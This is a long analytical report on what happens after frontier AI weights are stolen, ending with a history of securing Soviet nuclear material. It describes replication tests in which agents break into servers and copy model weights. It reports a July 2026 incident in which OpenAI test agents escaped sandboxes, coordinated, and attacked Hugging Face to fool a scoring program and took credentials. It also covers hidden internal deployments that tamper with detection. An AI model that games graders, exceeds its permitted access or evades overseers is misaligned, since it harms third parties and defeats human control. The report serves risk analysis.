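A model could skip some of these. It wouldn't have to pay for hijacked chips, and it wouldn't need to copy itself if it stayed on one rented server, though a single complaint to the host could get it shut down. Copies die out unless each one produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody stops it.

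Developers' safety rules give replication less weight than they used to. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards, but dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases.

### Replication tests

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) used 20 families of tasks to test separately whether a model could obtain resources, get weights out, deploy them on new computers and persist there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

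Those scores count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so they overstate how reliably a model can complete it. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time will score 50%. At that rate, it would complete four tasks in a row about once in 50,000 tries. Claude's actual success rates may have been much higher, but RepliBench did not test any model on the whole sequence.

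Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested several of the steps together in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a server, copy a model's weights and software onto it, and start the copy. The server had one easily exploited security flaw and no defenders, and the agent got no human help after the first instruction. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
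|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |

These rates leave out attempts in which the model refused, which were 77 of 124 for Qwen3.5-122B and 46 of 82 for GPT-5.4. Leaving them out makes little difference if a thief has trained the refusals away, but it matters for a model that would have to act on its own.

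The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, because they had no access to their own. Qwen would therefore have had to do any further copying. The results show how well a frontier model can install a large set of weights on a machine it has broken into, but they don't show that it can get its own weights out of Anthropic or OpenAI.

Qwen3.5-122B was better at breaking in than at copying. It gained full control of the target in 64% of attempts, but the copying agent it then started found the model files in only 26%. This sort of weakness may not last, since Qwen3.5-35B never completed a copy but its successor of the same size did so in 13% of attempts.

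The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another. When they started Qwen3.5-122B from a successful copy, it succeeded against the next target 9% of the time, and against the one after that 6%. Combined with the 19% success rate for the original break-in, these rates imply three copies in a row about once in 1,000 tries, although a real agent could retry after a failure. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers had supplied the targets, each with a suitable chip, and made sure every copy could find the next one.

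Models can now break in and set up a working copy without help, at least against easy targets. The experiments did not test whether they can do this against active defenders, or whether they can pay for chips.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident involved much better defended systems. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests, and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did instead. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying transcripts and messages.

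About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they had read a paper about the test and expected the scoring program to check how they got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn enough about that program to fool it. OpenAI's version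 didn't check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The evidence for this motive is fairly good, because the investigators could read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program. However, the investigators classified the sample using GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models under investigation, and they warn that it made mistakes elsewhere in their analysis.

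Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but few held back. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Very few considered alerting a human, and the investigators found no case of an agent doing so.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's technical report adds that they took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack then wound down in stages:

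| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment, probably because an outside process killed them |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 | Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
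| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference on the research model |

OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points to several signals that the company missed or did not act on. In late May, for example, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. OpenAI rebuilt the system that hosted the board in early July, which erased the messages, but the agents had a new board within days.

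### Did any weights leave OpenAI?

Nobody has reported that the agents took any model weights. OpenAI's accounts of what they took do not mention weights, and the agents had no obvious use for them, since they were looking for information about a test. The evidence comes mostly from OpenAI's own investigation, though the security firm CrowdStrike helped check the key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how far the break-in reached.

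The agents' commands ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, while the model that chose the commands apparently ran on OpenAI's chips throughout. Breaking out of a sandbox therefore did not move the model off those chips. Once OpenAI stopped running the model, the agents could do nothing more, regardless of any files they had left on other companies' servers. To keep operating, they would have needed a copy of the weights and somewhere else to run it. OpenAI later encrypted the research model and cut off researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026).

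The agents don't seem to have been trying to survive, since some deliberately risked or ended their own runs in experiments that might help the others. But an agent's work can still be used after its run ends. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, argues that the next step could be a hidden deployment inside an AI company. Writing in August and speaking only for herself, she expected that within six months frontier agents would be able to set one up and keep it going. They could then tamper with the systems meant to detect them and draw in newer models. Such a deployment would run on the developer's own chips, so the agents wouldn't have to rent any or move the weights.

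80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses METR's research on such deployments, suggests that training is enough to explain why a model would do this, even if it doesn't want freedom. Developers reward models for convincing people that they have solved a problem, and extra compute can help with a hard one. The July agents fit this account well. Cotra's timetable is more speculative because it assumes that agents will get much better at hiding from people, whereas the July agents put most of their effort into fooling an automated scorer.

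OpenAI has since found that its models can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. The July agents ran without either, and a stolen copy would too unless the thief wrote a substitute. A thief may therefore be more likely than a careful developer to lose control of a model by accident.

### Could a model pay its own rent?

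A model that escapes both its developer and any thief has to pay for chips or take them. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the sixteen chips needed for a trillion-parameter model cost about $35,000 a month. Rental prices vary with chip type and contract length, so the table below gives the monthly cost at several prices, both for this model and for the smaller ones from Palisade's tests.

| Model | Chips | At $2 per chip-hour | At $3 | At $5 |
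|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | $1,460 | $2,190 | $3,650 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2 | $2,920 | $4,380 | $7,300 |
| Trillion-parameter model | 16 | $23,360 | $35,040 | $58,400 |

At the 5,000 tokens a second assumed earlier, the trillion-parameter model could run fifty agents at 100 tokens a second each. Each agent would have to earn 96 cents an hour after any other expenses to cover the rent at $3.

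That is not much for a model that can write software, but no public test seems to show an agent earning enough to rent the chips it runs on. Competition would make it difficult to earn money from honest work. Anyone can rent the same chips, run a free model on them and sell its work, and a legitimate business also has a bank account and can sign contracts. The stolen model could charge more while it was better than the free ones, which would be about three months for a released model. After that, competition would push its income down towards the cost of the chips.

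Crime might pay better, since a single ransom of $420,000 would cover a year's rent. But a model acting alone would have to choose its own targets, a task that people did in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. It would also have to collect the ransom and convert it into a form of payment that a hosting company accepts. It might hire people to help, but they could cheat it or report it.

Even a profitable model would multiply slowly if it had to fund its own growth. If every copy earned 20% more than it cost and spent the profit on more chips, the number of copies would double in 3.8 months. Free models would probably have caught up with it by then.

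Hijacking chips is much faster, taking under an hour per copy in Palisade's demonstration, but the model used there fits on a single chip. A trillion-parameter model needs sixteen, and the owner of such expensive equipment is likely to notice someone else using it.

### Could hosts and police shut the copies down?

Hosting companies can switch off a copy running on rented servers as soon as they know about it, and cloud providers' customer checks may stop it from renting any. The owner of a hijacked server can disconnect it. The July incident gives some support to this view, since Hugging Face expelled the agents about two days after they first ran commands on its servers, and OpenAI then stopped the models completely.

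Noticing the problem was harder. OpenAI owned the machines and had the agents' transcripts, but it did not realise until 20 July that the agents had broken into Hugging Face nine days earlier. A hosting company knows less about its customers' work and might see only that one of them keeps sixteen chips busy around the clock, which is normal for an AI business. The first warning would more likely come from a victim or a failed payment.

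Defenders could stop the growth by removing copies as fast as new ones appear, without finding every copy at once. If the number of copies grows by 20% a month, removing one in six each month keeps it steady. If the copies double every day by hijacking servers, defenders have to remove half of them daily. Getting rid of the model is harder, because any surviving copy can start multiplying again.

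A law that makes developers install an off switch would help only with the copies they run themselves. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July. The act would require large developers to be able to suspend their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. That could stop a hidden deployment inside OpenAI, provided the agents had not tampered with the switch, but it would not stop someone from running stolen weights on a server in another country.

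The defenders' main advantage is that a model worth stealing is usually much larger than the models that could spread most easily, so it can run in far fewer places. Those smaller models fit on one or two chips, and anyone can already download models of that size. In some of Palisade's tests, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first server.

Police could do the least about a copy running in a government's own data centre. A state that had stolen the weights could shut off the power if it noticed it had lost control, but it would have good reason not to tell anyone. So if the model had already copied itself elsewhere, hosting companies in other countries might not know to look for it.

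## Which pathways are likeliest

Misuse is the most likely result of a theft, since almost any thief with enough chips will run the model, and the harm could begin within days. Publication of the weights is less likely but could be worse in the long run, because anyone with a copy can then misuse the model, study it or lose control of it. The ratings below are judgements based on the cases so far, none of which involved a stolen frontier model.

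| Pathway | Likelihood after a theft | Time until harm | Harm the theft adds | Can anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the thief | High | Days to weeks | Substantial for hacking, uncertain for biological weapons, small for fraud | Often, if the thief rents chips; rarely, if a state owns them |
| Reverse engineering | High for a state or company with its own AI developers, otherwise low | One month to many months | Up to a few months of progress, or more from an unreleased model | Not once engineers have learned from the model |
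| Onward proliferation | Low for a state thief, higher for others | Days after publication; unknown for a secret sale | Potentially the most, though a large model is useful only to people with enough chips | Defenders can pursue large users but cannot recall the files |
| Autonomous operation | Low at present | Hours per copy in tests; probably months to do serious harm | Little so far, but potentially extreme with more capable models | Usually, on rented or hijacked chips; hardly at all in a state's data centre |

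The evidence is strongest for misuse. Chinese state hackers and a group of hobbyists have both made an effort to use frontier models without permission, and having the weights would have let them use the models more freely. Chinese companies' distillation campaigns show a similar interest in copying models. But weights would give a rival only part of what it needs to build its own models because, as RAND notes, algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

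The likelihood of proliferation is harder to judge, because the best-known leaks are cases in which someone did publish the weights.

The low rating for autonomous operation rests partly on forecasts. Dean gives the leading company's best model in *AI 2027* less than a 1% chance of copying itself out in December 2026, rising to 30% a year later. By then the fictional model makes AI research 1,000 times as fast, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about current models. In *Will the Hugging Face incident swarm be confirmed*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 people put the chance at 7% that anyone will confirm before 2027 that the July agents took OpenAI's weights. That is a small group, and the agents could have taken weights without anyone confirming it.

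### What each kind of thief would do

RAND's security levels come with rough budgets for the attackers at each level, which Dean reproduces. The table uses these for states and criminals.

| Thief | Resources for the theft | Likeliest use of the model | Would it publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Up to $1 billion and about 1,000 people for a top priority | Secret hacking and AI research | Rarely |
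| Criminal group | Up to $1 million and about ten professionals | Ransom attacks, or selling the weights | Sometimes |
| Insider or activist | Often little money, but an insider has access | Publication, or a sale to a state | Usually, if the motive is ideological |
| The model itself | Whatever access its work requires | Keeping itself running | It has no obvious reason to |

States would probably commit most thefts, because security at OpenAI and Anthropic is thought to be at or just below the level that stops criminal groups but not states. At a security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. People who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than most. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*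 says that China has strong incentives to steal models that companies use only internally. It also cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that China-related hacking rose 150% in 2024.

A sanctioned state can also get chips it is not supposed to have. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to run more than 300 copies of a trillion-parameter model at sixteen chips per copy.

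A criminal group has fewer chips and more reason to sell the weights, but it may not find many buyers. Banerjee assumes only countries racing to build very advanced AI would pay for weights, and a gang might be wary of dealing with their intelligence services. It could instead demand money from the developer, as ransomware gangs do when they threaten to publish a company's files. If the developer refused, the gang might publish the weights to make its next threat more believable.

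Insider theft is hard to assign to one pathway, because an employee might take the weights for a cause, for money or under pressure from a foreign government. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Sella Nevo of RAND gave the example of 50 employees who can read the weights, each with a hypothetical 2% chance of leaking them. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Dean assumes that in December 2026, 20 of the 2,000 employees with access to OpenBrain's most valuable research secrets are leaking them to China, so many insider thefts might really be state thefts.

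A model trying to steal its own weights is already inside the developer's systems, but it has to move a very large file out. A commenter on *But have the weights left the server?*, a post about the July incident, argues that this is much harder than escaping from a sandbox because developers limit how much data can leave their systems. The incident fits that argument, since the agents escaped from their sandboxes but are not known to have taken any weights.

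### How one theft leads to another

A state that steals weights has to protect them from other thieves, and even the best-equipped agencies sometimes fail to protect their secrets. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered hacking tools from the US National Security Agency for sale. It found few buyers and published many of the tools in April 2017. Within three months, others had used one of them in two worldwide cyberattacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. The White House put the damage from NotPetya alone at $10 billion.

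A more recent case involved no publication at all. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a toolkit of 23 exploits for breaking into iPhones, which changed hands during 2025:

| When Google saw it | Who was using it | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of a company that sells surveillance tools | A few selected people |
| Summer 2025 | Suspected Russian spies | Visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites |
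| End of 2025 | Criminals operating from China | Anyone who visited their fake finance sites with a vulnerable iPhone |

Google does not know how the toolkit passed from one group to the next, but suspects a second-hand market in such tools. The toolkit was out of date, since Apple had fixed one of the newest flaws it exploited in January 2024. The criminals wanted it anyway because many people had not updated their phones. Stolen weights could likewise be worth something to a second or third owner after the first had moved on to a better model.

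Weights are less convenient to pass around than an iPhone toolkit because a buyer needs servers to run them. This should reduce the number of buyers but would do little to prevent a second theft. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* warns that a sophisticated group that steals weights could spread them by selling them, publishing them or storing them carelessly, and criticizes AI companies for avoiding the subject.

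A chain of thefts could start with a model acting alone. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* describes how an escaped model might pay for its computers through crime, then lose a copy of itself to human criminals because its security was poor. Conversely, a gang that buys weights from a spy might run the model with so little supervision that it escapes.

Publishing the weights opens all these routes at once. Criminals who could never have broken into Anthropic could download the model, rival companies could study it, and someone could release it as a worm. But a secret sale adds only one holder, who has a reason to keep the weights from everyone else.

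### How often would a theft end in publication?

Nobody has data on which pathways are most likely, so the following calculation only illustrates how the answer depends on who steals the weights. Suppose states commit 80% of thefts, criminals 15% and activists 5%. Suppose also that states release the weights publicly, deliberately or through carelessness, after 5% of their thefts, criminals after 40% and activists after 90%.

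| Thief | Share of thefts | Chance of public release | Releases per 100 thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 80% | 5% | 4.0 |
| Criminals | 15% | 40% | 6.0 |
| Activists | 5% | 90% | 4.5 |
| All | 100% | | 14.5 |

The weights are released after 14.5% of thefts. Criminals and activists commit a fifth of the thefts but cause 72% of the releases (10.5 of the 14.5 percentage points). The next table changes one assumption at a time. When the share of thefts by states changes, criminals still commit three times as many thefts as activists.

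| Changed assumption | Thefts that end in release | Releases caused by criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 72% |
| States release 1% instead of 5% | 11.3% | 93% |
| States release 15% | 22.5% | 47% |
| Criminals release 10% instead of 40% | 10.0% | 60% |
| Criminals release 80% | 20.5% | 80% |
| Activists release 50% instead of 90% | 12.5% | 68% |
| States commit 95% of thefts instead of 80% | 7.4% | 36% |
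| States commit 60% of thefts | 24.0% | 88% |

The conclusion that criminals and activists cause most releases depends mainly on what states do. It fails if states release the weights more than about 13% of the time, or if they commit nearly all of the thefts. It holds even if the estimates for criminals and activists change by a large amount.

A second theft could raise the chance of release after a theft by a state to almost 13%, even if no state wants to publish. If a state has a 20% chance of losing its copy to another thief, and that thief has a 40% chance of publishing it, the second theft adds an 8% chance of release. Combining this with the original 5% gives 1 − (0.95 × 0.92), or 12.6%. Release would then follow 20.6% of all thefts, and just under half of the releases would start with a theft by a state.

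The chance of release also grows with repeated thefts. If each theft had a 14.5% chance of leading to a public release, five independent thefts would have a 54% chance of producing at least one.

With the original numbers, security that stopped every criminal and activist but no state would prevent only a fifth of the thefts but almost three quarters of the releases. This is a good argument for SL3, even though SL3 would not stop the most capable thieves.

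### Which pathway experts fear most

AI Lab Watch reached a similar conclusion in 2025 without any such calculation. It considered SL3 appropriate for the models of that time because criminals might steal the weights and then publish them or otherwise let them spread. It expected such a spread to increase the risk of biological attacks somewhat.

Banerjee, by contrast, would worry less about criminals than about states, which would be "worse and scarier", even if AI made hacking so easy that weak groups could steal weights. That is probably right about what each thief could do alone, since a criminal group has far fewer chips and staff than a state. But it leaves out the possibility that a weak group would publish the weights, making them available to many stronger actors, including states that had failed to steal the model themselves.

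In 2024, Nevo was most worried about terrorists, rogue states or anarchist hackers using a stolen model "to do something terrible". He was particularly concerned about biology because he thought no other technology could kill as many people. He said that stolen weights might be less useful for competition between countries once the developer had a better model, but that they could still help someone commit a terrible act.

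Others put a rival state's progress first. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft could wipe out years of a country's technological advantage and make the race to build AI more dangerous, though it also mentions systematic abuse. AI Lab Watch expects a rival's progress to become the bigger problem. If a rival can immediately steal any model that speeds up AI research, a developer that slows down for safety risks falling behind.

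People who expect models to become much more capable and to have goals their developers did not intend put autonomous operation first. Leike has called self-exfiltration a key dangerous capability. AI Lab Watch is also particularly worried about future models that hack the data centre they run in, which could happen without the weights leaving it. Dean forecasts the odds of a successful escape rising from under 1% to 30% in a year. Someone who accepts this forecast could reasonably dismiss the pathway in 2026 and put it first in 2027.

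These experts disagree less than their rankings suggest. Nevo's concern and AI Lab Watch's short-term concern are about what a thief could do with a model soon after stealing it, while the worries about races and escape mostly involve models that don't exist yet. Banerjee ranks thieves rather than pathways.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a broader survey that helps somewhat with the ranking. The survey covered AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They less often mentioned transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

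The experts' answers support ranking hacking as a likelier harm than biological attacks, although none of the published highlights deals with stolen weights, and AI errors in infrastructure have little to do with theft. Cybercrime is also already common. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if quickly.

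### Does a theft matter if free models are close behind?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that theft adds little, because the best free models are only a few months behind and a thief gets early access to something that everyone will soon have. Gomes argues that capable open-weight models already circulate and that restricting access may push people towards providers with less oversight without making anyone much safer. Gomes is writing about open releases rather than theft, but a similar doubt applies to spending heavily on protecting a model that will soon have a free equivalent.

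Criminals have little reason to steal a model for the many tasks that a freely available one can do at lower cost. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the cost of running models on hacking tasks they could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro, which cost $0.28. The difference would be smaller for a thief, who would pay for chips rather than Anthropic's advertised price.

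This argument is convincing for most fraud, and for any plan slow enough that free models would catch up before it was finished. It is much weaker for unreleased models. If a developer uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and free models take another three months to match it, a thief who steals it at the start has a seven-month lead. Some models are never meant for release, such as the research model behind most of the July agents.

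The sceptic also assumes that somebody will publish an equally capable model. The developer of an open-weight model can test it first and hold it back if it seems too dangerous, and a government can press the developer to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a thief faces few of the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that encourage companies to be careful. If every open-weight developer withheld a certain ability, a stolen model might be the only unguarded source of it for years.

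Some abilities also take longer to reach open-weight models. AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on short hacking tasks but nearly seven months behind on a long attack against a simulated company network. These gaps were mostly smaller than the six to ten months AISI had measured in 2025. However, AISI cautioned that its results did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. Kimi K3 has since narrowed the gap on the simulated network, but it was still far behind at attacking browsers. A thief who steals a model just after a large advance gains a bigger advantage over open-weight models than the average gap implies.

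Even a short lead is enough for some kinds of harm. A thief could use the stolen model for a few weeks to break into many networks and leave hidden ways back in, which would still work after free models had caught up. AISI describes the months before free models catch up as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and fix flaws. Defenders lose that time if a thief has the same model, and they may not know about the theft. When Dean's group asked ten workshop participants how likely the US government was to learn within a month that a state had stolen frontier weights, they put the chance at only 47%.

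Nevo is right that a stolen model remains dangerous after its developer has built a better one. But once an equally capable model is freely available, the stolen one no longer gives the thief an advantage, and the theft has only made the danger arrive sooner. How much that matters depends on whether defenders would have used the extra months well.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a more political case for patience about open-weight models. It estimates that closed companies are about six months ahead, which gives them time to warn everyone and prepare. It also predicts that governments will react strongly to the first small disasters, such as a costly wave of hacking or an anthrax attack that kills two people, long before anything much worse happens. Secret theft undermines both arguments, because the thief gets the dangerous ability at the same time as the companies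 meant to give the warning, and a ban on new open releases would not affect a file the thief already has.

The post acknowledges that its case is weakest for bioterrorism. Attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that AI might go from making attackers twice as effective to making them a thousand times as effective before anyone attempts one. There would then be no small disaster to prompt a response. Theft makes this more likely, because an attacker could go straight from weak free models to a much stronger one.

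## Securing and tracing nuclear material after the Soviet collapse

Governments have had to keep dangerous material away from other states, criminals and dishonest employees before. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left behind hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials that make nuclear bombs explode. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion, compared with less than 1% in natural uranium. Weapon designers prefer about 90%. For more than twenty years, the United States paid to guard, count and remove this material, most of it in Russia.

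### The danger in 1991

A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 made the US Congress worry about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons. That November, senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed an amendment that let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million to help the Soviet Union and its successors destroy, transport and safeguard their weapons. This became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn-Lugar. *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) recounts Nunn's warning that the world was about to see either the greatest destruction of nuclear weapons in history or the greatest spread of them.

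Nuclear material had to be secured as well as finished warheads. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites a 2013 estimate that Russia held at least 617,000 kg of highly enriched uranium and 120,000 kg of plutonium. A bomb can take as little as 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium or 8 kg of plutonium, so the stockpile would be enough for almost 40,000 bombs if all of it were weapon-grade.

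Outsiders did not know how much nuclear material there was. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, disclosed a stock of up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, more than American analysts had thought. In a July 1994 cable, the US embassy in Moscow reported that workers at two nuclear weapons laboratories had gone three months without pay, and warned that this made theft more likely (National Security Archive, 2014).

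### What the United States paid for

In 1995 the US Energy Department set up a programme to protect uranium and plutonium outside warheads. According to GAO, the department spent more than $1 billion on this work in Russia, or roughly $25,000 for each bomb's worth of material in the stockpile. By 2010 the programme was concentrating on 25 sites. It paid for fences, cameras and equipment to track and weigh material, trained Russian staff, and improved shipment security. Russia never let the Americans into major facilities in three closed cities that had produced material for weapons.

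Spending on threat reduction as a whole was much larger. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* gives a total of about $1.65 billion for the 2013 fiscal year, but this includes chemical and biological weapons and work in other parts of the world. It puts the administration's request for the former Soviet states alone at around $880 million that year, of which $519 million was for the Defense Department.

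The two countries also reduced the amount of material that needed guarding. Under a 20-year deal signed in 1994, Russia sold uranium from dismantled warheads to the United States as fuel for power plants. Other projects moved material to fewer, better-protected sites and converted research reactors to run without highly enriched uranium.

### Why Russia accepted help and later refused it

Russia accepted help from its former enemy because it lacked the money and the political will to secure its weapons and materials alone. It was never entirely comfortable with the arrangement. At the signing of the fuel deal, Mikhailov suggested that the United States was taking advantage of Russia's situation.

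By 2012 Russia could pay for much of the work itself and no longer wanted American contractors in sensitive military facilities. It let the main legal agreement lapse in June 2013, which ended the Defense Department's work with the Russian military. The Energy Department carried on under a narrower agreement and expected to keep helping until 2018.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2014 and the resulting American sanctions ended most of the remaining cooperation. In December 2014, Russia told the United States that it would stop nearly all joint work on nuclear security. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, told PRI (2015) that it was no longer politically possible for Russian leaders to present their country as too weak to manage its own material. Congress was also losing patience, and in December 2014 it voted to withhold the $92.3 million requested for the following year's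 work.

Security upgrades at eight sites were unfinished, as Arms Control Today (2015) reported, and American money for radiation detectors at Russian borders stopped. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, said it would resume cooperation only on the basis of "equality, mutual benefit, and respect". Most of the equipment was already in place, according to Deep Cuts' *US Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, but it still needed staff to maintain it and use it properly.

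Little information has come out since. Experts told GAO that Russian sites had probably kept up their defences against outsiders but were unlikely to be adequately protected against their own employees. GAO asked to interview Russian officials, but the Russian government refused.

### Project Sapphire

Kazakhstan chose to give up its nuclear material. In 1993 Vitaly Mette, the director of the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the country's north-east, offered to sell an American diplomat, Andy Weber, about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium. The uranium was left over from a Soviet submarine project that ended in 1981, and Moscow had apparently forgotten about it. When Weber and an American nuclear engineer went to see it in March 1994, they found it behind an old-fashioned padlock, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*.

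Tests showed that the uranium was about 90% uranium-235. In October, 31 Americans arrived to take it away in a secret operation called Project Sapphire. The *Project Sapphire After Action Report* lists 2,200 kg of material containing roughly 600 kg of uranium-235, which the plant kept in 1,032 assorted containers. The material was a mix of metal, oxide pellets, and fuel rods and scrap that also contained beryllium.

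The team worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, for four weeks to repack everything into 448 shipping containers. Air Force transport planes flew the containers to Delaware on 20 and 21 November, refuelling in the air, and trucks took them on to a secure plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Technicians there were to blend the uranium down by mixing it with less enriched uranium until it was useful only as reactor fuel. Bringing one kilogram from 90% to 4% enrichment takes about 26 kg of natural uranium, and reversing the process would require an enrichment plant.

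The operation had its own security problems. Team members phoned home on ordinary local lines, and some discussed classified technical matters in their hotel, where foreigners could hear them. Bad weather, mechanical faults and poor communication delayed the flights by several days.

The Americans had removed enough uranium for about two dozen bombs, at 25 kg each. At the plant, they also found crates of beryllium addressed to Tehran. RFE/RL treats these as confirmation that Iran might have acquired the uranium, since beryllium can be used in warheads. The crates suggest that Iran had dealt with the plant, but they don't prove that it knew about the uranium.

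The United States reportedly paid Kazakhstan tens of millions of dollars for the uranium, though neither government has confirmed the sum. President Nursultan Nazarbayev had already agreed to send the Soviet warheads on Kazakhstan's territory to Russia, and he did not object to giving up the uranium as well. Russia wanted to keep its own weapons and most of its material, so the Americans could not fly the Russian stockpile to Tennessee.

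### The Podolsk theft

Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, worked with highly enriched uranium at the Luch plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow. In 1992, as inflation destroyed the value of his salary, he read a newspaper story about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium, and he decided to do the same. He described how he did it in a 1996 PBS Frontline interview, which is mistakenly titled *Yuri Smirnov*.

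Smirnov waited until his colleagues went out for a smoke, filled a small vial with about 60 grams of uranium powder, wiped it clean and took it home in his bag. The plant had no radiation detectors at its exits, and nobody searched bags. He kept the powder in a jar on his balcony. By September he had taken 1,538 grams this way, about one-sixteenth of what a bomb needs. He hoped to sell it for $500, enough for a refrigerator and a stove, but had no buyer in mind.

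The police caught Smirnov by accident in October. He was at the railway station, going to Moscow to look for a buyer, when he met some neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries. Officers detained the whole group, and Smirnov told them what was in his lead-lined containers. He could have received ten years in prison, according to PBS, but the court gave him three years' probation.

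The plant had not noticed that anything was missing. Its rules allowed for up to 3% of the uranium to be lost as "irretrievable loss", because some powder spills or sticks to equipment. Smirnov worked carefully, lost less than the rules allowed, and took part of the difference. He also weighed the uranium and kept the records himself, so he knew exactly how much he could take. He said afterwards that the plant could not add the recovered uranium to its totals because its books already balanced without it.

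### How accounting finds a theft

Material accounting means measuring nuclear material and recording where it goes, so that a loss shows up as a shortfall. At the end of each period, a plant compares what it should have with what it does have:

inventory difference = (opening stock + receipts) − (closing stock + shipments)

A difference above zero can mean that material left without permission, but it can also come from spills, slightly inaccurate scales and chemical tests, or uranium that collects in pipes and ducts. The plant therefore has to decide how large a difference to ignore. Raising the limit reduces the time staff waste investigating errors but makes them more likely to miss thefts.

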